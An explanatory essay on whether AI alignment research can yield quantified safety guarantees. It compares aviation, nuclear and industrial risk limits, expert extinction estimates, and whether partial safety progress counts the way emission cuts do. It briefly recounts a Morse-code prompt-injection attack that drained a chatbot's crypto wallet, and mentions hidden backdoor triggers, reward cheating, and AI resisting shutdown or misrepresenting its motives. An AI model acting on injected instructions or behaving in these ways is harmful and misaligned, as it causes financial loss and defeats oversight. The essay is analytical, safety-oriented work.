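# Whether alignment research can yield strong guarantees for highly capable AI

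## What is a safety guarantee for an AI system?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers and users intend. Alignment is also the property this research seeks. A system is aligned when its aims and behaviour match those intentions, and misaligned when it pursues other aims. It is an open question whether this research could ever produce a guarantee. That would require showing that a system more capable than people will not cause a catastrophe, with the sort of confidence regulators demand before an aircraft carries passengers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices should meet standards at least as strict.

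The question is most pressing for superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, excludes only tasks such as tic-tac-toe, where nobody can do much better than a competent human. He worries that such a system might "go rogue", which means seeking power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended, such as by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives or gathering resources without permission. If this happens on a large enough scale and people fail to correct it, they lose control permanently.

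### Where a model's behaviour comes from

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the program should do, and another programmer can read it. Today's general-purpose AI models are instead neural networks, large webs of simple calculations whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers pre-train a model by giving it enormous quantities of text and other data, from which it typically learns to predict the next word. Whenever it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little, and this continues for weeks or months.

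Developers then make the model useful through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from people's judgements of the outputs, or from an automatic check of whether a calculation or code is correct. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as a web browser, a memory or a payment tool. The combination is an AI system, and if it pursues goals over many steps with little supervision, it is an AI agent.

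No one writes the rules by which the model chooses its words or actions. Researchers can inspect the model's weights, but what it has learned is spread across so many of them that, as Bengio and colleagues report, researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output.

The training target does not settle the matter either. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which it can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the reward does not express what the developers want. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices may learn to clear them without checking them if it is rewarded for the number it clears. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal. If every invoice in training came from a genuine supplier, the agent may learn to pay any invoice rather than only those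 from genuine suppliers, and nobody would notice until a forged invoice arrived.

In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He adds that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks developers cannot yet rely on any of the available remedies. Bengio and colleagues are more measured about the danger but similarly conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

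### Property, conditions, confidence

A guarantee states a property that a system has, the conditions under which it has it, and the degree of confidence that the evidence supports. This three-part division comes from older work on software. *Proposed Approach*, the core chapter of a 2007 National Academies report on dependable software, starts from the observation that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. It concludes that anyone who calls a system dependable must specify the properties, the assumptions about its environment, and the level of dependability, preferably as a number. Elsewhere in the report, the committee held that the word "dependable" has no useful meaning for a given system until somebody has made its intended effects and surroundings explicit.

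The same goes for "safe" and "aligned". Even "in line with human intentions" doesn't specify whether the intentions are the developer's, the user's or society's. Carlsmith lists several claims that people conflate when they talk about solving alignment. "Permanent safety" would mean that humans never lose control of AI. "Safety at all scales" would extend to the most powerful AI agents anyone could ever build. "Complete alignment" would require an AI that fully shares the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Hechooses a weaker standard, which requires that people have built superintelligent agents, can safely use their main abilities, and have not lost control so far. Even a sound argument that nobody can guarantee permanent safety may not refute this weaker claim.

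### One payment agent, five kinds of support

Suppose the company with the invoice agent asks for a single property, that the agent never sends money to an account that is not on an approved list. Transfers that this rule would forbid have already happened. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, a chatbot with a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker sent the wallet a token that raised Grok's permissions, then got Grok to decode a Morse code message and pass the transfer instruction hidden in it to Bankrbot, a bot that could move funds. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. In another case, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, apparently without being tricked, sent its entire holding, about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320.

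*APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment agents under attack, describes two points at which such a transfer can fail. The model can refuse to request it, or a separate check between the model and the payment tool can block it. What anyone can prove depends on which of the two stops the transfer.

The strongest support is a formal proof, and the separate check is the place to get one. The company keeps the bank credentials away from the model and hands them to a guard, a short conventional program. The guard reads the recipient of each requested payment, looks it up in the approved list *L*, and signs the payment only if it finds the account there. The requirement fits on one line:

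for every request *r*: if the guard signs *r*, then recipient(*r*) ∈ *L*

Software can check a proof that the guard's code meets this requirement for every possible request. The proof does not depend on the model's reasoning, so the guard gives the same refusal to an agent tricked by a message in Morse code as to an agent with misaligned aims of its own.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a more elaborate guard for agents that trade on a blockchain. The guard runs the requested transactions on a local copy of the chain and checks their effects against the owner's policy. It then derives conditions that provably imply the policy, and the wallet enforces those conditions in the same indivisible step as the transactions. If prices or balances have changed since the check, either the policy still holds or the whole batch reverts.

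But the proof assumes that the policy is correct. It gives no protection if the agent holds the signing key and can reach the wallet by an unguarded path. The agent can also still lose money through transactions that the policy permits, up to a budget for each session. The invoice guard has a similar weakness. Its proof would remain valid even if a fraudster used a forged letter about a supplier's new bank details to get his own account onto the approved list and was then paid.

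If the company relaxes the conditions slightly, it can no longer prove that failure is impossible, but it can prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. Suppose the stored list may become corrupted, so the guard checks two copies on separate machines and signs only if both show the account. Each copy wrongly shows a given unlisted account with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both copies do so with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000,000. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that two independent components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n* fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the premises could be false. For example, the errors would not be independent if a careless administrator edited both copies.

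The bound also weakens with repetition. If each request to pay an unlisted account succeeds with probability at most ε, regardless of what happened before it, then the chance of handling *N* such requests without a wrong payment is at least (1 − ε)^*N*. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is about 99 per cent for 10,000 requests and about 37 per cent for a million.

An asymptotic guarantee is a claim that the error shrinks towards zero as computation, data or training grows, and it contains no such figure. For example, the company might have no guard and rely on the model having learned to refuse unlisted accounts. A theorem about the training method might show that the rate of wrong payments tends to zero as the number of training rounds *n* increases. A rate of 100/√*n* satisfies the theorem, but it is still one in ten after a million rounds and takes ten billion rounds to fall to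 one in 1,000. The theorem holds throughout, so the company cannot use it to work out how low its current rate is.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow asymptotic guarantees into their definition of guaranteed safety. On their scale of verification methods from 0 to 10, however, they reserve "strong guarantees" for level 8 and above, where a formula gives the remaining gap after a finite amount of work. (Buhl and colleagues use "asymptotic guarantee" in a looser sense, for an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment.)

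Tests can provide a statistical estimate of an AI system's current failure rate. If an agent makes a wrong payment with probability *p* on each trial, it passes *n* independent trials without error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 4,603, this is about one per cent. So a company that observes that many trials without an error can say, with 99 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate just below that limit, an agent that handles 10,000 similar cases a year could still make nearly ten wrong payments.

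The estimate also depends on trials that resemble real use and on a reliable way to recognise a failure. *APort Vault* does well on recognition, because it counts any executed payment to a recipient that the policy did not permit as a failure. Its attacks are also realistic, because people competing for a $6,500 prize made 4,371 attempts on a live agent. If an agent withstood all of them, the formula would put its failure rate below about one in 950, provided the attempts were independent samples of what the agent will meet later. But the attempts came from 1,128 sessions, so many were variations by the same person. Nearly 98 per cent of them also fell within one week in March 2026, and later attackers will have read about them.

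Tests have one advantage over the proof about the guard, which is that they can also cover the list itself. Testers can send the accounts department a forged letter and see whether money leaves the company.

A reasoned argument from mixed evidence, which engineers call a safety case when they set it out formally, has the widest scope. The company might point to the proof about the guard, a rule that staff telephone a supplier before changing its bank details, the results of the attack trials, and a $5,000 limit on any single payment. It concludes from these that misdirected payments will very probably cost it less than $50,000 a year. This claim covers the staff and the list as well as the software. But the company can now claim only that misdirected payments will be rare and the losses bearable, rather than that they will never happen. A reviewer has to judge whether "very probably" is justified,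 because no calculation yields it.

This order ranks the five by how much of each claim rests on mathematics, which does not always match how useful they are. For example, a manager who must decide soon may prefer 4,600 trials without a failure to a theorem about infinite training.

### From an unlisted account to harm

The payment rule refers only to an account number and a list, both of which a computer can look up. Following the rule does not guarantee that the agent never harms the company. An agent can keep to the list and still pay the same supplier twice, or pay a genuine invoice three weeks early and leave too little in the bank for wages. It can also satisfy the rule by refusing every payment until the suppliers stop delivering.

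Stating the broader property requires describing what payments lead to. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish requirements on a system's outputs, which a verifier can check directly, from requirements on outcomes, which need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the company, this model would have to cover suppliers, staff, banks and courts. "Harm" is also vague. Whether paying a struggling supplier in advance harms the company depends on what would have happened otherwise, and reasonable directors will disagree.

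A measurable stand-in, such as "the balance never falls by more than two per cent in a day", can be met in harmful ways. An agent that plans well can meet this one by holding back bills until the suppliers sue. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people or machines aim at it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, above all for a system with strong planning abilities. Their scale for safety specifications runs from 0 to 7, with hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3, hand-written rules for comprehensive properties at level 6, and an account of everything humans might want, in every context, at level 7. The payment rule belongs at level 3. "This superintelligence will not bring about a catastrophe" is a statement about outcomes across the whole world, and nobody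 has a list of approved actions to check it against.

### Being safe and showing it

The invoice agent and its surroundings determine whether it will ever pay an unlisted account, but anyone trying to show that it never will is limited by the available evidence. For example, two agents without a guard could have identical test records even if one would never make such a payment and the other would make it whenever an invoice contains a certain odd phrase. Testing would distinguish them only if a tester happened to try that phrase.

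The second agent is plausible. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on hidden triggers that are cryptographically hard to find without already knowing them. They also note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat the lack of a proof as evidence that a system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues treat the two matters separately. They take no position on how likely misalignment is in general, and ask how a developer could argue robustly that a particular system is not misaligned.

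A person can therefore expect things to go well while doubting that alignment research can deliver strong guarantees. Rules for developers can be based on either what is likely to happen or what can be guaranteed. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI proposed at the end of November 2026 that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. Under such a rule, a developer that could not produce this evidence would have to hold back even a harmless system.

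## How unlikely would a catastrophe have to be?

A developer that must demonstrate "sufficient" safeguards needs to know how much is sufficient. Engineers in other dangerous industries usually answer with a probability per unit of activity, such as an hour of flight or a year of running a reactor. The unit matters because a one-in-a-million chance per flight is a far greater risk than a one-in-a-million chance per century.

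### Aircraft and reactors

The best-known figure applies to airliners. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, says that each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A catastrophic failure condition is a particular failure, such as the loss of all power to the flight controls, that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

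The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the overall chance of a crash. It dates from the 1960s, when British officials were working on the standards for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted such faults to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking the total across all hazards proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft designed under these rules have had an acceptable record, but it does not treat it as a target for the accident rate.

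Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours in total, so a failure condition at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of ever occurring in it. If each aircraft has 100 such conditions, its chance of a catastrophic system failure is about 3 in 10,000 per year.

In addition to the calculation, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. It also rejects a low calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

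For nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an objective for severe core damage of one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). NRC (1997) traces this number to a May 1987 letter in which an advisory committee proposed it as a subsidiary objective under the commission's broader safety goals. The NRC intended those goals for general use, not for decisions about particular licences.

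At exactly this rate, 100 reactors would have one core damage accident per century on average. Such an accident would not necessarily kill anyone, because further barriers stand between the damaged fuel and the public. When both standards are expressed per year, the airliner standard is no stricter than the reactor standard, although one in a billion sounds much more demanding than one in 10,000.

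### More deaths, lower limits

Neither number changes with the size of the accident. For example, the airliner limit is the same for a plane with 20 passengers as for one with 400. A societal risk curve, also called an F-N curve, accounts for size by plotting the yearly frequency (*F*) of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published one point on such a curve. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and on ministers' political judgement that the risk remaining there after improvements was just tolerable.

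To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for assessing chemical sites, assumes a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer:

highest tolerable frequency of *N* or more deaths = 0.01/*N* per year

For 50 deaths this gives the original one in 5,000 a year, for 1,000 deaths one in 100,000, and for eight billion deaths about one in 800 billion. But the last figure should not serve as a standard. HSE warns that its criterion may not hold even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. It also says there is no agreed way to weigh irreversible effects on future generations, which would matter a great deal for extinction.

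HSE also limits the risk to an individual, and that limit can be applied to extinction without such extrapolation. For a member of the public who bears a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is a one-in-10,000 chance of death per year. HSE regards one in a million as broadly acceptable. Extinction would kill everyone, so an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year would expose each person to 100 times the one-in-10,000 limit, even without considering how many others would die.

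### What Russell and Tegmark ask of AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants a similar regime for AI. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that Russell has proposed requiring developers to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, he asks governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he said in December 2025 that companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from reactors or asteroids.

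His exact figures vary. Koch reports him as saying that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he puts the meltdown figure at one in ten million a year and the acceptable extinction risk between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Both of his meltdown figures are far below the American standard for core damage, the NRC's objective of one in 10,000.

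The size of the gap also depends on the period over which the risk is spread. Russell's range of 100,000 to a million fits a present extinction risk of about one in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century. If the whole 10 per cent fell in a single year, the systems would be 10 million to 100 million times too dangerous. His argument holds in either case, because a regulator would refuse permission in both.

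| Event | Proposed or official limit | Counted against |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | about 1 in 1 billion | each flight hour |
| Severe core damage in a US reactor | 1 in 10,000 | each reactor-year |
| Industrial accident that kills 50 or more people in Britain | 1 in 5,000 | each site, each year |
| Death of one member of the public in Britain | 1 in 10,000 | each exposed person, each year |
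| Human extinction, in Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | the whole world, apparently each year |

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people can, should be illegal unless it comes at least with quantitative safety bounds. For loss of control, such a bound would be a calculated upper limit on the probability that it happens, but Tegmark doesn't say how low that limit must be. He compares his proposal to the rule that nobody may sell a drug in the United States without figures on how many people will suffer side effects.

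The comparison works well for the burden of proof, since the company has to produce the evidence before it sells the product, but less well for the method. A drug company can give its drug to several thousand patients and count how many fall ill, but no one can run a trial in which some outcomes are human extinction.

### What people estimate now

Public estimates of the risk are much higher than any of these limits. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which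 need not mean extinction.

More optimistic researchers also give figures that no aviation regulator would accept. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in January 2026 lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction to 5–8 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent.

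In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Of the leaders and researchers who answered, 59 let the organisers publish their responses. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent.

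But the survey is weak evidence of how large the risk is. People who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it, a bias the organisers pointed out. One critic guessed that the circles the organisers invited people from account for only about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The attendees also read and discuss one another's work, so similar answers from 59 of them are not independent evidence. Nor can anyone check their record at forecasting human extinction, because there are no past cases to test it against.

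The question also covered every cause, not only AI, and combined extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which he or she thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

The results were very different in a forecasting tournament that brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasts. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Spread over the 77 years from 2023, one in a million comes to about one in 80 million a year, which is slightly above Russell's limit, while 37 per cent comes to an annual risk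 several hundred thousand times the limit.

### A small risk, repeated

Hubinger's 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. If it stays at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving five centuries is below 1 per cent. A lower constant risk only postpones the problem. At 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of survival falls to about 37 per cent after 10,000 years.

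The total risk can stay low, however, if the yearly risk falls quickly. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks are 1, 0.5, 0.25 per cent and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2 per cent. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is slightly less than this sum, because a catastrophe can happen only once.

Survival over an unlimited future has a positive probability only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. The risk must therefore fall towards zero, but that alone is not enough. Risks of 1 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of 1 per cent, and so on, fall towards zero, yet their sum grows without limit, though it reaches only about 5 per cent after a century. A more practical worry is that the risk might stop falling. If it halves each year until it reaches 0.1 per cent and then stays there, the chance of catastrophe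 within a century is about 11 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if it keeps halving.

A safety claim about one AI system therefore doesn't show that people will remain safe. If companies double the number of dangerous systems they operate every year, the risk from each system must fall to a quarter of its previous level each year for the total risk to halve. Newer systems may also be more capable, which makes this harder. A regulator who sets a limit per system would have to lower it as the number of systems grows, much as the Concorde officials divided their total among 100 failure conditions.

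### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a developer does produce a very low figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the public should not simply adopt it. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is then

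P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were. The first term is then about one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated risk. Lowering the calculated risk would barely change this total, because nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible would only set the first term to zero, so the total would still be about one in 100,000.

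One in 1,000 is a fair, perhaps generous, estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the background theory, the model that applies it to a case, or the calculation. For instance, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A bug in a common Java search program went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists.

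Physicists faced the same problem when some people feared that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the safety argument is far greater. The same article points out that a mistake would mean only that the calculation no longer showed the collider to be safe, not that the collider was dangerous.

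When a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any correction will raise the figure, because there is hardly any room below it. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that errors can go in either direction, so the true risk could just as well be lower than the calculated one.

How far the probability rises depends on what a person would believe without the argument. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with an election model that gives one candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model is flawed, a person who previously thought the race even should move back towards 50 per cent. In a lottery with a billion players, one in a billion was already a reasonable estimate of a given player's chance of winning, so doubts about the model need not change it.

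The disagreement about AI therefore reappears in the second term. The higher someone's initial estimate of the risk, the smaller the chance of a flaw must be to reassure them. Someone who shares the summit's median of 25 per cent, and would return to it if the safety argument failed, is left with a risk of about one in 4,000 if the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000. To reduce that risk to one in 100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be one in 25 million. A forecaster who started at one in a million would hardly worry about the flaw.

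Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second argument that is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chances multiply, as they did for the two copies of the approved list, to one in a million. If the risk is 1 per cent when both arguments fail, the second term falls to one in 100 million, which is Russell's more lenient limit. But if both arguments rely on the same theory of how AI systems learn, a mistake in that theory could defeat both.

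### The objection from false precision

Many people distrust such numbers altogether. Aircraft makers have records of how often valves, wires and computers fail, but nobody has such records for superintelligent AI. If a regulator demands a probability anyway, a developer can multiply a few guesses and report one in 100 million. The figure would look scientific and might persuade officials to stop asking questions, yet confirming it by testing would take hundreds of millions of trials.

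Aviation practice gives the objection some support. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations vary so much that no one can determine the probabilities. For complex electronics and software, it supplements the usual analysis with checks on how engineers specify, build and verify the system. It also says that its numerical methods complement engineering judgement and do not replace it.

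When the FAA exempts equipment from having to meet a number, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. When an applicant offers a number, the agency expects the applicant to justify the assumptions, data and method. That justification makes numbers worth asking for even when they are uncertain, because a critic can challenge a stated assumption more easily than a developer's general confidence that its system is safe.

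The comparison with Russell's limit doesn't require much precision either. Ord and colleagues similarly say that even crude estimates in their own formula can change how people see a risk. A regulator who must distinguish one in ten from one in 100 million can tolerate an estimate that is off by a factor of 100.

The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt a developer who claims a tiny risk on the basis of guesses, but it gives little reason to stop requiring the developer to justify its claim. If the lowest upper limit on the risk that the developer can defend is 1 per cent, it has failed Russell's test. The regulator can refuse permission on that ground without knowing whether the true risk is one in ten or one in a million.

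## Does partial progress on AI safety count the way partial emission cuts do?

Suppose alignment research cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. A regulator who applied Russell's limit would refuse permission both before and after the research, but many people would still think the research well worth doing. They are often thinking of climate policy, where a wind farm is considered useful even though it can't stop global warming by itself.

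The comparison with emission cuts came up in April 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Buck Shlegeris's post about career planning, *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (2023). Shlegeris described a "midgame" in which AI has gone mainstream but AGI is not yet imminent. He planned as if it would last four more years, and he saw alignment work during it largely as practice for later.

One commenter, Greg Colbourn, thought the final phase might be only about two years away and suggested a global moratorium on AGI. Another, Sharmake, thought this was too alarmed and saw some chance of a breakthrough in alignment comparable to what had happened with global warming. Colbourn rejected the comparison because emission cuts and clean technologies all add up, whereas alignment is "much more all or nothing". He said the two problems would be alike only if emissions grew exponentially while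 the threshold for runaway warming fell every year, until a single start-up could emit enough to end the world.

Sharmake pointed to a training method that had made models more aligned as they received more data. Colbourn replied that people were still getting around GPT-4's safeguards. He called OpenAI's announcement that GPT-4 followed its policies on sensitive requests 29 per cent more often "the opposite of reassuring", and argued that the number of ways a system can fail has to shrink as its power grows, down to zero for a superintelligence.

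Colbourn read the figure as a 29 per cent reduction in harm, which may be wrong. If the older model followed the policies half the time, GPT-4 did so 64.5 per cent of the time, and failures did fall by 29 per cent. But if the older model did so 70 per cent of the time, GPT-4 reached about 90 per cent, and failures fell by two-thirds. A better figure would not have answered his objection, because he was worried about a single-failure risk, in which one failure is enough to cause irrecoverable harm. Emission cuts are cumulative mitigation, in which every cut lowers the total harm roughly in proportion to its size.

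### Why every tonne counts

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, found in 2021 that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which would cause 1.08°C of warming at the best-estimate rate. The actual warming by the 2010s was about 1.07°C, but the close match is partly a coincidence, because other gases and particles also affect the temperature.

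A country that avoids emitting a billion tonnes of CO2 prevents about 0.00045°C of warming. The effect is tiny, but it hardly depends on what anyone else does. If a neighbouring country abandons its programme, the world gets warmer, but it is still about 0.00045°C cooler than if both had given up.

Missing a climate target doesn't cancel the benefit of partial emission cuts. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, calls targets such as 1.5°C rallying cries, because each tenth of a degree makes the effects somewhat worse. The essay argues that most AI risks are similar. For example, a filter that stops a tenth of AI-written spam does roughly a tenth of the good of one that stops all of it. The essay makes one big exception, for the threshold at which AI could escape human control, and says nobody knows where that threshold lies.

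### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists classify public goods by how individual contributions combine. Jack Hirshleifer set out the main types in 1983, and Scott Barrett applied them to global problems in a 2007 book. Emission cuts are an aggregate-effort good, for which only the total matters. For a weakest-link good, the result depends on the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along his own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest section. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution matters. If one country deflects an asteroid, the other countries' efforts make no difference.

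Alignment has features of all three. Finding a method is close to a best-shot problem, because once one laboratory publishes a cheap and reliable method, the others can copy it. Using the method is closer to a weakest-link problem, at least if a single misaligned superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose 20 developers each have a 99 per cent chance of building a safe system, and their failures are independent. The chance that all 20 systems are safe is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. If one developer cuts corners and has only a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all 20 are safe drops to 41 per cent. If the other 19 then made their systems perfectly safe, it would rise only to 50 per cent. Bringing the careless developer up to the standard of the rest would return it to 82 per cent.

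When all the developers are careful, however, the same formula behaves almost like a sum. Twenty developers with a risk of 1 per cent each have a combined risk of 18 per cent, close to the sum of 20 per cent. If one developer eliminates its risk, the combined risk falls by about 0.8 of a percentage point. If all of them halve their risks, it falls to below 10 per cent. Partial progress by each developer then counts in nearly the same way as partial emission cuts. Colbourn's contrast is much stronger when one developer is reckless.

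The weakest-link description may be too pessimistic, because the first aligned superintelligence might protect people from later, misaligned ones. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) lists as one reason for racing the belief that the first to build a controllable superintelligence could permanently end strategic competition. If that belief is right, one success would be enough, though people outside the winning company or country might dislike how it was used.

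The description may also be too optimistic. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), "Alignment does not compose", so developers who have aligned each system still have to show that the group is aligned. If so, twenty individually safe systems could cause a catastrophe together, and 82 per cent would be too high. The evidence is weaker than the claim, however. The paper cites studies in which safety training or shared objectives failed to produce desirable behaviour in groups of agents, but it concedes that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

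### Five problems that all need solving

The same multiplication can apply to problems within a single system. For instance, developers might have to state the right goal, get the model to adopt it, notice any deception, keep the goal intact as the model becomes more capable, and finish before a less careful competitor launches.

If AI safety requires solving five problems, and researchers have an independent 20 per cent chance of solving each, their chance of solving all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. Improving the odds on one problem from 20 to 90 per cent raises the total only to 0.14 per cent. If they start at 80 per cent on each problem, their overall chance is 33 per cent, and improving one to 90 per cent raises it to 37 per cent. The second improvement adds more than 35 times as much to the overall chance, even though it improves the odds on one problem by 10 percentage points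 rather than 70.

The value of a breakthrough therefore depends on progress on the other problems. In the table, all five problems start at 20 per cent and rise to 90 per cent one at a time.

| Problems at 90 per cent | Problems still at 20 per cent | Chance of solving all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.65% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 0 | 59% |

The first breakthrough adds about a tenth of a percentage point and the fifth adds 46, but the fifth adds that much only because the other four came before it. A funder who judged each breakthrough by the odds right after it might well cancel the programme after the first. Emission cuts don't have this problem, because each tonne avoided prevents about the same amount of warming, whether early or late.

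This assumes that all five problems must be solved. If they are instead five alternative methods, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 20 per cent chance of working, then the overall chance of success is 67 per cent. Raising one method's chance to 90 per cent raises the overall chance to 96 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about every research result and still disagree about whether alignment is hopeless, because they disagree about whether all five must succeed or only one.

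### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Partial progress on alignment can be valuable even if the outcome is all or nothing. Let *D* be the amount of work that alignment requires, and let *e* be the amount researchers do before someone builds a superintelligence. People avoid catastrophe only if *e* is at least *D*. If everyone knew that *D* was 70, the first 69 units of work would be useless without the last one. But nobody knows *D*, so each unit of work can raise the chance that *e* is at least *D*.

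Suppose it could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is then

P(*D* ≤ *e*) = *e*/100

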